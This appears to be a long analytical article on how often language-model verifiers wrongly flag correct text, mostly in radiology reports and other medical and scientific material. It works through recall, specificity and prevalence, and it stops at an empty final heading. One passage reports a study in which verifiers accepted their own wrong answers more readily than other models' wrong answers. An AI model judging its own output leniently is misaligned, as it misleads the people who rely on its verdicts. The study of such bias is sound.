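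Harsh instructions can be reasonable when false alarms do little harm. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write exam questions about medical images and another to filter them. The filter is told to assume that "the item is not excellent" and to withhold a point whenever it can come up with slightly better wording. It accepted 13,087 of 22,903 drafts that had passed a basic screening. The 43% it rejected probably include many sound questions, but a model can always write more. False alarms are more of a burden when the flags are on a clinician's notes, because someone has to read each one.

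### Details that the source does not repeat

Verifiers also reject statements that the source supports in substance but not word for word. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, built a system that checks claims from peer reviews against the scientific papers under review. To test it they also took 500 claims directly from the papers, so the right label for each of these is Supported. Five verifiers read passages that a search had retrieved from the paper, and gave a different label to between 10% and 26% of the claims, depending on the model and the search method. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues then read 150 of these errors, 30 from each verifier:

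| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier had the right passage, but the passage didn't repeat some detail exactly | 83 | 55.3% |
| The search didn't find the supporting passage | 54 | 36.0% |
| The verifier's output was too garbled to contain a label | 13 | 8.7% |

The details included exact counts, numerical thresholds and pointers to appendices. One claim gave a model's score on an image task as 44.91%, and GPT-5 mini labeled it Not Determined because it did not confirm the precise figure. Another claim described several compression techniques tested under five settings. GPT-5 mini labeled it Partially Supported because it judged the list incomplete.

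Most of these objections were mild. GPT-5 mini labelled 83.1% of the claims Supported, 9.5% Partially Supported, 5.1% Not Determined and 2.3% Not Supported. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 2.3% if only Not Supported counts as a flag, or 16.9% if anything short of Supported does.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues separately tested how verifiers do with better evidence, which reading errors by hand doesn't show. They gave each verifier the exact paragraph that the claim came from. The table compares the resulting false-alarm rates with those for passages found by one of the better search methods.

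| Verifier | Passages found by search | Exact paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 18.4% |

Almost all of o4-mini's false alarms disappeared, so poor evidence must have caused most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved very little, so strictness is the most likely cause of its false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because it had relied on the surrounding text. The 55% figure for strictness is an average over verifiers that seem to fail for different reasons.

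In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found similar strictness in a verifier they trained to reason before answering. It sometimes rejected a claim because the document didn't explicitly state every part of it, which they call "overcautiousness". In one case, it rejected a correct claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes, even though the project's name includes it. Overcautiousness accounted for 41.4% of the verifier's errors on scientific claims and 25.0% on mathematical ones. These are shares of its errors, so we can't tell from them how many correct claims it rejected. The verifier also has only a billion parameters, and larger models may fail differently.

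Differences in units can also lead verifiers to flag correct statements. One model in the radiology test preferred centimetres to millimetres. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, MiniCheck, a specialised verifier with seven billion parameters, rejects the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gives the boiling point as 212°F.

In medicine, though, a small discrepancy can be a real error, like the heart-rate threshold in the cardiology study that was off by five beats per minute. Telling a verifier to be less strict about all details would make it miss errors like that, so it has to distinguish details that change a statement's meaning from those that don't.

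A system's labels can make this distinction harder to see. VeriFact's "Not Supported" label covers claims that the record contradicts or supports only in part. Chung and colleagues give the example of a summary that attributes a man's intubation to worsening septic shock. The record confirms the intubation but gives a procedure as the reason, so the objection is fair. But a claim with one harmless unconfirmed detail would get the same label as a claim that was entirely wrong. VeriFact also marked the same man's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as Not Supported. The facts it retrieved showed extensive heart problems but didn't mention cardiomyopathy, so by VeriFact's definitions the label should probably have been Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues didn't count partly supported claims separately, so we don't know how many false alarms come from merging them with contradicted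 ones.

### Missing evidence and out-of-date knowledge

The Peerify test with exact paragraphs showed that better evidence can remove most of a verifier's false alarms. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared two sources of evidence for medical claims. It took 300 answers that doctors had given to patients on Reddit, used a language model to expand them with explanations and expressions of empathy, and split the results into claims. The verifier, Mistral Small 3, accepted 93% of the claims when it checked them against the doctor's original answer, but 63% when it checked the same claims against passages retrieved from medical literature.

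The 30-point gap must come from the evidence, since nothing else changed, but not all of the gap is false alarms. A doctor's answer can be wrong, and it can also confirm statements that no textbook could, such as a remark about having spoken to the patient's own doctor. After reading the verifier's output, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues concluded that the verifier rejected true claims mainly because it lacked relevant passages.

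When a verifier checks a statement against a patient's record, the supporting fact may be in the record but not be retrieved. Chung and colleagues varied the number of facts that VeriFact retrieved for each claim, up to a maximum of 50, and found that this number mattered more than any other setting they tried. VeriFact's labels moved closer to the clinicians' verdicts as the number rose, and the improvement hadn't levelled off at 50. Better retrieval can't help if the record lacks the supporting facts. Chung and colleagues expect that VeriFact would label much of a correct note Not Addressed for a new patient whose old records aren't in the system.

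Giving the verifier the whole document doesn't always reduce false flags. o4-mini wrongly rejected 13.4% of Peerify's supported claims when given the full paper, compared with 9.6% when given only the passages from the best search method.

Some verifiers have no source to consult and must rely on what they learned in training. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested this by asking models whether entries in a reference list were genuine. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the genuine entries in a set made up mostly of papers from 2021 to 2023. On 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, it flagged 75.9%. Eight of the 12 models, including GPT-5.1, flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers.

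Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the most recent training data, flagged only 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers, almost the same as their rates for older ones. They may be better at handling unfamiliar papers, or their training data may have included these papers. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two explanations. Outdated knowledge could plausibly explain GPT-5.1's increase, but the older and newer papers may also differ in other ways. A verifier that checks clinical text from memory could flag correct statements about a new drug or a revised guideline for the same reason, although HALLMARK didn't test that.

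Letting a model look up citations can help it catch more false ones but also make it flag more genuine ones. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to three databases of papers, its recall rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.9, meaning the model got better at telling genuine citations from false ones, and c fell from about −0.4 to −0.9, meaning it became more likely to flag both. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate rose much more, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when it could use a citation-checking program that Kim and colleagues had written.

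Kim and colleagues blame the false alarms on how the models treated failed searches. Each database covers only part of the literature, so a genuine paper is often missing from one of them, but the models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match. The same program did far less harm when it checked every entry first and passed only the unresolved ones to Sonnet 4.6, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7% and recall of 99.0%. This is a best case, because Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, but it suggests that access to a search tool wasn't itself the problem. A clinical verifier could make the same mistake by treating one missing record as proof that something never happened.

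### Claims that lose their context

Many verifiers check one claim at a time, so software has to split the text first. Medical statements often depend on a condition, and splitting can remove it. One answer in the MedScore study says that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore, a popular fact-checking method designed around biographies, split this sentence into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they" may recommend that the patient see a specialist. The answer doesn't make either of the first two claims, and the third leaves out the condition.

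Huang, DeLucia and colleagues compared FActScore's method of splitting answers into claims with their own, which instructs the model to keep conditions and leave out remarks that nobody could check. GPT-4o then judged each claim from its own knowledge. It rated 32% of the claims from FActScore's method true and 70% of those from the new method, although both sets came from the same answers. On a second collection of answers, written by Yahoo users, the figures were 35% and 82%.

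Only the splitting changed in this experiment, so splitting can greatly alter how many claims a verifier rejects. Lost conditions explain only part of the difference. Two annotators examined the claims from three of the answers and judged 17 of FActScore's 75 claims incomplete, compared with 4 of the new method's 39. FActScore also produced 21 claims that made no sense without the surrounding text and 21 that were impossible to verify. Some claims fell into more than one group.

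GPT-4o may have been right to reject many of these claims as worded. The false alarm comes when software then counts the rejected claim as an error in the original sentence. Improving the verifier wouldn't fix this, and a more careful one might reject even more of the distorted claims. OpenBioLLM, a medical model based on Llama 3, accepted 84% of FActScore's claims and 95% of the others. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues think it was simply worse at recognising invalid claims.

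Lost context can also hide errors. Once a claim has become very general, it resembles many passages in the medical literature, and a verifier may accept it based on any one of them.

In one example from VeriFact, a summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and said that they showed no evidence of various conditions, including orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. The splitter produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis. The original sentence was normal clinical shorthand, but the claim is nonsense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart.

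Leaving sentences whole also causes problems. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in summaries written by clinicians were fragments, instructions, questions or other text that nobody could label as true or false. Among claims a language model extracted from the same summaries, the share was 0.4%. Clinicians also agreed with one another more often about extracted claims than about whole sentences.

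### When verifiers accept too much instead

By contrast, Gupta and Joshi found in their October 2026 survey that language-model verifiers tend to err towards accepting answers when their grades are used as rewards in training. In one study they cite, a language model checking answers to mathematics problems missed 33.6% of the wrong answers and flagged 16.2% of the correct ones. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which missed only 2.0% of the wrong answers in another study but flagged 39.2% of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it.

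Together, the studies suggest that verifiers are more likely to flag correct statements when they have to search for faults without a reference answer, treat missing evidence as an error, or face difficult or unfamiliar material. They are more likely to accept text that closely resembles the source or that they wrote themselves. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, and some of these conditions have much better support than others.

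Whether a model is too strict or too lenient can depend on the subject matter. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on general text such as news, the most common error of the small verifier that was too cautious about scientific claims was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. The language of the text may have a similar effect, as it seemed to for some of Zhang and Beheshti's models.

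Difficulty also affects which correct answers get flagged. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a verifier without reference answers flagged 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. If clinical verifiers behave the same way, they would raise most of their false alarms on complicated patients, where clinicians also need the most time to check them. They might also miss more of the errors in text written by stronger models.

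A verifier may also judge text differently if it wrote the text itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on more than 20,000 answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each answer. Every verifier was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after statistical adjustments for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. A system like VeriFact, in which the same Llama model wrote and judged the summaries, could be too strict about a clinician's correct statements and too lenient about its own mistakes.

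Changing the prompt can make a verifier flag more or fewer statements, but the effect is limited. Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of their citation prompt on four models. Each model's false-alarm rate varied by between 10 and 37 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models that reviewed scientific manuscripts caught 12.1% of the known errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with one that asked them to verify the content. These low detection rates don't rule out over-criticism, because a reviewer can miss real errors and still object to correct passages.

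## How many flags are false when most clinical text is correct?

In most of the clinical tests described so far, at least half of the notes contained an error. Errors are much rarer in reports that a hospital has finished and signed. Because nearly all of those reports are correct, a verifier that flags only a small share of correct text can still raise more false flags than true ones.

### Precision at different error rates

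Bayes' rule gives a verifier's precision from its recall (r), its specificity (s) and the prevalence of errors (p). Among N reports, p × N contain an error, and the verifier flags r × p × N of those. The other (1 − p) × N reports are correct, and it flags (1 − s) × (1 − p) × N of them. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = r × p / [r × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)]

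Suppose a verifier with 95% recall and 90% specificity checks 1,000 reports. If 500 of them contain an error, it flags 475 of those and 50 of the correct ones. If only 10 contain an error, it flags nine or ten of those and 99 of the 990 correct ones.

| Reports with an error | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 5% | 48 | 95 | 33% |
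| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |

The same relationship is easier to use as a ratio:

true flags per false alarm = r / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

The first fraction, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio, describes the verifier. Here it is 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5. The second fraction is the odds that a report is wrong before anyone has checked it. Those odds are 1 to 1 when half the reports are wrong and 1 to 99 when 1% are.

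When errors are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. At 1% prevalence, catching every error would raise precision from 8.8% to 9.2%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to 49%. These calculations assume that recall and specificity don't change with prevalence, which may not hold if the reports used to measure them differ from the ones a hospital wants checked.

### GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports

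*Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on altered and unaltered reports. The study used 10,300 head CT reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. It paired 300 of these with altered versions containing errors, then used 200 of the resulting 600 texts to adjust the setup and 400 to test it. GPT-4 caught 84% of interpretive errors, such as a finding missing from the conclusion, and 89% of factual errors, such as a wrong measurement. Human readers caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors and took 82 to 121 seconds per report, while GPT-4 took 16.

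The other 10,000 reports were unaltered, and physicians had deemed them free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 real errors in them, but its precision was 5%. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, puts the precision at 6%, or roughly 15 false alarms for each real error. Given 96 real errors, these figures imply about 1,800 false alarms at 5% precision and about 1,500 at 6%, so GPT-4 flagged between 15% and 18% of the correct reports.

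The same recall and specificity would have given a precision of about 84% if half of the reports had been wrong. GPT-4's actual recall on the 10,000 reports is unknown, because measuring it would require searching the 8,000 or so unflagged reports for missed errors.

Kim, Lee and colleagues got a similar result with o3, a later OpenAI model designed to reason before answering. With a single prompt, o3 flagged 191 of 1,000 real reports from MIMIC-III, and only 12 of those flags marked a real error, a precision of 6%. Their main subject was a three-pass system that raised precision to 16%. The sample had 250 reports of each type, and the types differed a great deal:

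| Type of report | Average length | Real errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 154 words | 2 | 17 |
| Ultrasound | 188 words | 3 | 27 |
| MRI | 340 words | 3 | 50 |
| CT | 375 words | 4 | 85 |

o3 wrongly flagged about a third of the CT reports but only 7% of the X-ray reports. Longer reports give a verifier more statements to object to, although length can't be the only cause. On a separate set of chest X-ray reports that averaged just 46 words, o3 also flagged about 7% by mistake. In the head CT study, false alarms were more common when a report's conclusion listed more findings, according to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*. A hospital's overall precision will therefore depend on its mix of scans as well as on how many of its reports are wrong.

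### Why tests with inserted errors look better

In the proofreading test by Salam and colleagues, four models caught 1,275 inserted errors between them. They raised one false alarm in 80 readings of error-free reports and none in the 100 altered reports. Their combined precision was more than 99.9%, compared with 5% or 6% for GPT-4 on real head CT reports.

Much of that contrast comes from prevalence, the share of reports that contain errors. Salam and colleagues used a set in which five in six reports contained errors, usually about four each. One false alarm in 80 readings is a rate of 1.25%. If only 1% of reports contained errors, a verifier with that rate would raise about 12 false alarms for every 10 true flags, even if it caught every faulty report. More than half of its flags would be false.

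Prevalence can't explain why the models flagged 1.25% of correct reports in one study and at least 15% in the other, since both rates count only error-free reports. The small sample probably isn't the main reason either. A model that wrongly flags 15% to 18% of correct reports would have only a 2% to 4% chance of raising no false alarms on the 20 error-free reports, and several models are unlikely to have all done so by chance. Still, researchers would need about 300 error-free reports with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that a verifier's specificity is at least 99%.

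The test reports were also cleaner than real ones. Radiologists wrote them for the test, basing them on real reports. Real reports contain headers, old dates and dictation slips that a verifier can wrongly flag as contradictions. In one report that Kim, Lee and colleagues describe, the header mentioned one earlier scan and the text mentioned another. o3 flagged the two dates as a conflict, although both were legitimate.

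The studies counted different things as errors. One header read "s/p chest removal" ("s/p" means "after"), where the text correctly said "chest tube removal". o3 flagged the difference, but the reviewers called this a false alarm because a missing word in a header wasn't one of the clinical errors they were looking for. Salam and colleagues asked their models to find typographical errors, so the same flag might have counted as a success in their test. They also didn't count objections that a model presented as suggestions. In the head CT study, by contrast, the false alarms often concerned minor details, according to *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, an article on HealthManagement.org. Kim, Kim and colleagues judged 14% of the false alarms potentially beneficial.

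Inserting errors affects recall more directly than specificity. People who insert errors tend to choose ones that another reader could recognise, while the errors that remain in finished reports are ones that doctors overlooked. A verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of real errors than of inserted ones, which would lower its precision further and make the formula above too optimistic even with the right prevalence.

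### Real reports with far fewer false alarms

Three other studies of real reports found much higher precision. The reasons differ, and only some of them involve better verifiers.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 800 Chinese emergency reports to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with six example reports in the prompt. The model flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117 of them.

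Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, combined the votes of GPT-4 and a Llama 3 70B model they had trained for the task. Together, the models flagged 606 of 55,339 reports from a New York hospital (HealthManagement.org, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Improve Radiology Report Accuracy*). Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both confirmed an error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

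The largest study is *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, and found errors in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.90, which implies about 490 false alarms.

| Verifier | Reports | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
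| GPT-4, head CT | 10,000 | 96 | about 1,500 to 1,800 | 5% to 6% |
| o3, single prompt | 1,000 | 12 | 179 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 800 | 117 | 90 | 57% |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, voting | 55,339 | about 300 to 490 | about 110 to 310 | 50% to 82% |
| Qwen3 | 95,582 | about 4,390 | about 490 | 90% |

DeepSeek-R1's precision was about ten times GPT-4's, mainly because more of the reports it checked contained errors. At least 15% of the emergency reports it checked had an error, compared with about 1% of the head CT reports GPT-4 checked. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged at least 13% of the correct reports, which isn't much better than GPT-4's 15% to 18%. The abstract describes the 800 emergency reports as "verified", but the methods section describes them as "unverified" and says the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's output with the final reviewed versions. The high error rate fits unreviewed drafts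 better. If so, a larger share of a verifier's flags would be right if it ran before a senior doctor's review, because there would be more errors to find.

Shen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 reports, half of them with inserted errors. With the same example reports in the prompt, its precision was 91.5%, and it raised 5 false alarms per 100 reports, compared with 11 per 100 on the real reports. The choice of reports could account for a difference this large, because the false-alarm rate also varied widely between artificial tests. Without the examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 16.5% of the reports in one such test and 4% in another.

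Qwen3's precision depends much more on its specificity than on prevalence. For every 1,000 reports, it produced about 46 true flags and 5 false alarms. On the head CT reports, GPT-4 produced about 10 true flags and 150 to 180 false alarms per 1,000. Higher prevalence can explain Qwen3's larger number of true flags, but not a thirtyfold difference in false alarms. At 1% prevalence, with the same recall and specificity, Qwen3's precision would still be about 65%.

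Wang and colleagues report a specificity of 0.99 for Qwen3. Because that figure is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, which would mean between about 460 and 1,370 false alarms over 91,151 correct reports. The precision of 0.90 implies about 490 false alarms, so the specificity must have been close to 99.5%. When errors are rare, half a percentage point of specificity can matter more than several points of recall.

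Qwen3's advantage over GPT-4 probably comes partly from the definition of an error. Wang and colleagues counted typing mistakes, wrong numbering and ambiguous punctuation as errors, and these are easier to judge than what a doctor chose to put in the conclusion. Qwen3's precision was almost perfect on numbering and punctuation errors, but 0.83 on omissions and 0.75 on contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. The head CT study concentrated on errors of clinical content, the kind Qwen3 also handled less well.

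Two details suggest some caution about the Kunming result. The two radiologists initially disagreed about whether a report contained an error in 2.1% of cases, or nearly 2,000 reports, yet Qwen3 differed from their final labels in only about 530. This is possible, because a joint decision corrects slips by either reader, but the match is surprisingly close. Wang and colleagues also don't explain why Qwen3's accuracy was only 0.96 on the 10,000 reports they used to choose between models, compared with 0.99 on the full collection, which included those reports. If the two figures measure the same thing, 0.96 is hardly better than never flagging anything, which would be right about 95% of the time on the full collection. On 44,839 reports from a second hospital, Qwen3's balanced accuracy was 0.94, down from 0.98 at the first.

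Sun, Teichman and colleagues achieved high precision by flagging very few reports. Their two models flagged 1.1% of reports and wrongly flagged well under 1% of the correct ones. Flagging so few limits false alarms, but nobody knows how many errors the models missed without a search of the unflagged reports. The precision estimate also depends on which radiologist judges the flags, since the two reviewers disagreed about 64 of the 200 flagged reports.

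### Real errors in samples with too many of them

A test can use real errors made by doctors and still contain an unrealistic proportion of reports with errors. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, started with 4,480 reports that had records of later changes. They excluded reports that needed a second look at the images, changes of diagnosis and controversial cases, which left 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught 89% of the errors in the main test set of 1,263 reports. Every report in that set had an error, so it can't be used to measure how often a verifier flags correct reports.

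Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms in a smaller test that combined the other 100 faulty reports with 100 error-free ones. The false-alarm rate was 3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Junior radiologists averaged 1%, senior radiologists 0%, and readers with no medical training 17%. DeepSeek-R1's recall in this test was 83%, so its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 22%. If the 3% means 3 false alarms in 100 error-free reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%, and the precision could be anywhere from about 9% to nearly 60%.

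The labels may also have favored DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, and then language models, including DeepSeek-R1, suggested more for a senior radiologist to accept or reject. Errors that DeepSeek-R1 suggested could therefore become part of the standard used to test it. Excluding controversial reports probably helped every model, because correct statements are most likely to look wrong in those reports.

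The same study included 100 error-free English reports from MIMIC-III, which was also the source of the reports in the GPT-4 and o3 results. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 5% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4%, compared with about 18% for o3. The models, prompts and selection of reports all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. This study's prompt told models to check for five kinds of error and not to change the original text, which may have discouraged objections to wording.

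A hospital in Wuhan, China, uses the error detector RadCLARE in its daily work. Pan, Lou and colleagues (*RadCLARE*, 2025) built it from BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and trained it on 1.4 million radiology reports and on artificial errors. In a test on 1,000 reports, it found 437 of 506 errors and wrongly flagged 58 reports, for a precision of 88.3%.

The published accuracy implies that roughly half of those 1,000 reports contained an error. Yet Pan and colleagues give an error rate of 4.19% for the 571,264 reports from which they drew the sample. They say they chose the reports at random but don't explain why errors were twelve times as common in the sample. RadCLARE wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct reports in the test. If 4.19% of reports contained an error, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 24%.

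That estimate may be too low. There were more than half a million reports, too many for the researchers to check by hand, so the 4.19% may come from RadCLARE's flags. In that case, RadCLARE flagged only about 4% of ordinary reports, including both correct flags and false alarms, so its false-alarm rate on them must be well below 12%. The test sample would then have been unusually difficult as well as unusually full of errors.

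After the hospital introduced RadCLARE, the error rate in finished reports fell to 0.85%. A successful verifier can make later checks less precise because fewer errors remain to be found. If a second verifier with the same sensitivity and specificity as RadCLARE had in testing read the corrected reports, only about 6% of its flags would be right.

Low precision isn't limited to large language models. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, describes a commercial program that checked reports for confusion between left and right. Of the 898 reports it flagged, 64% were false alarms. The review calls this a "false-positive rate", which usually means the share of correct reports that are flagged, but here it means the share of flags that were wrong, or 1 minus precision. The two can differ greatly when most reports are correct. GPT-4 flagged 15% to 18% of the correct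 head CT reports, but about 95% of its flags were wrong.

### The strongest models of 2026

Wang and colleagues compared five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 real reports. They chose Qwen3 because it had the highest accuracy, and they give no false-alarm rate for the other models in the article's main text. Nobody seems to have published such a rate for any of the strongest models of late 2026 on clinical text that researchers haven't altered or chosen for its errors.

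The closest substitute is the August 2026 test by Fox and colleagues, in which an OpenAI model given the narrower prompt flagged just over half of the correct MEDEC texts. If 1% of texts contained an error, the model would raise about 60 false alarms for each real error it caught, or about 20 with the threshold set to flag only 10% of correct texts. Most errors in MEDEC are wrong medical judgments, so these numbers don't predict how the model would do on routine radiology reports. Stronger models may have much better specificity on such reports, but a high score on a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect texts wouldn't be enough to show it.

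## How often does an apparent false alarm turn out to be a real error?

If the person who labelled a text as correct missed an error and a verifier finds it, the study counts a false alarm. Some of the measured over-criticism could therefore be mistakes by the human labellers. When researchers have rechecked such flags, the share that marked real errors has ranged from about one in twenty to more than four in five.

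The formula for precision explains much of that range, if prevalence is taken as the share of supposedly correct texts that contain an error nobody noticed. For a verifier with 80% recall, the table gives the share of apparent false alarms that would be real errors:

| Supposedly correct texts with a hidden error | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
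| 20% | 67% | 95% |

More of a verifier's apparent false alarms are real errors when the verifier is better and the labels are worse. But unlabeled errors can't explain very high false-alarm rates. In Zhang and Beheshti's test, Gemma 3-4B flagged 93% of the notes labeled correct. Even if a quarter of those notes had contained errors and Gemma had flagged them all, it would still have flagged 90% of the rest. The same assumption would lower the 53% rate that Fox and colleagues measured for an OpenAI model to 37%, which is still high.

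### Proofs that graders had marked correct

Huang and colleagues used a procedure that rejects a mathematical proof if any of several checks finds a fault. They ran it on human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted a solution as correct only if it had full marks. They then read 10 or 20 of each model's rejections of solutions with full marks.

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor error | Groundless objection |
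|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most rejections by the three stronger models had found critical errors, but the majority was narrow, at 27 of 50, and for GPT-5 alone it was 9 of 20. The difference in groundless objections is much clearer, at 8 of 50 for the stronger models and 18 of 20 for Qwen, the smallest model.

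GPT-5 mini rejected 15% of the proofs labelled correct. If the 20 rejected proofs that Huang and colleagues read were typical, the model's real false-alarm rate was about 8% if objections to minor errors count as false alarms, and about 3% if they don't.

Huang and colleagues designed the procedure and judged the objections themselves. That is less of a problem in mathematics than in medicine, because a reader can check whether a step follows. They also took the result as support for using GPT-5 to label a new set of proofs. Researchers can use that set to test weaker verifiers, but not to detect over-criticism by GPT-5, because the set treats GPT-5's own verdicts as correct.

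### Medical facts that the first readers missed

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports the largest reversal on medical text. Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 from a prompt designed to insert an error. Twenty medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked the answers section by section. At least two people read each of 1,741 sections containing claims, but only six sections had readers who all agreed there was an error. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, but its precision was 2% because it also flagged many sections that all their readers had passed.

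Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections, nearly all of them in dispute, to two new groups. Medical experts judged them mostly from their own knowledge, while fact-checkers had to look for sources. The experts confirmed 530 of GPT-5's 592 flags and the fact-checkers confirmed 514. GPT-5's precision was 90% against either group's revised labels. A typical first reader had caught only about a fifth of the errors. Among the first readers, medical professionals caught the smallest share, possibly because they were the only ones who didn't have to look anything up.

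Goodman, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, studied a related task, in which GPT-4 Turbo read hospital admission notes and decided whether the patient had lived in a long-term care facility, such as a nursing home, in the past year. Among 1,067 notes from Johns Hopkins Hospital, the model produced 41 apparent false alarms, where it answered "yes" and the human reader had answered "no". A second reading found that the human reader had been wrong in 35 of them. Correcting those 35 labels would raise the model's precision from 52% to about 93%.

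At a second hospital system, in Maryland, the same researchers attributed the 21 apparent false alarms to errors by the model, which had, for example, counted independent retirement housing as long-term care. Two things probably explain the difference from Hopkins. The Maryland labels were likely better, because two readers produced them after agreeing closely on a trial batch, while a single research assistant read each Hopkins note. The Hopkins result also came from a prompt that Goodman and colleagues had revised to prevent the mistakes seen in Maryland. The revision cut the apparent false alarms at Hopkins from about 70 to 41 and presumably removed many of the model's own errors.

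*Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt et al., 2026) compared a language model's reading of patients' records with an official cancer registry. The model flagged 134 recurrences that the registry didn't support. The researchers attributed 38 of these to errors by the model, and a radiologist checked the other 96 against the patients' scans, which can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the notes. Of those 96, 64 were real recurrences missing from the registry. Most of the remaining 32 were duplicates or cases the prompt hadn't prepared the model to judge.

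### Flags that experts rejected

Other reviews mostly found the original text correct. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, audited CIViC, a public database of what gene variants mean for cancer patients. Their verifier, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task, compared each entry with passages from its source paper three times and flagged the entry if any verdict was unexpected. It flagged 278 of 1,431 entries. An expert was able to check 245 of these and found that 91 (37%) needed revision or had already been rejected.

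That 37% overstates how many hidden errors the verifier found, because the database's editors had already rejected 25 of the 91 entries. Of the other 66, 29 used a term that was too broad or too narrow, and 17 needed a more complex format that the database introduced in 2023. Only 16 were general human errors, such as naming the wrong cancer. An entry that has since become outdated is worth flagging, but its author didn't make a mistake.

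The share was lowest in the head CT study, where 5% or 6% of GPT-4's flags on supposedly error-free reports marked real errors. The formula predicts a similar share for a verifier of modest specificity when about 1% of texts contain a hidden error.

A second review sometimes can't determine which answer was right. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (2026) compared GPT-5 with a human consensus on a score that summarizes a patient's other illnesses. The two disagreed in 51 of 200 cases. Reviewers sided with GPT-5 in 33% of these and with the consensus in 43%, and couldn't reach a definite answer in the rest. When GPT-5 was also given the scoring guidelines, disagreements rose to 61, and reviewers sided with it in only 16% of them.

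### How a flag can sway its reviewer

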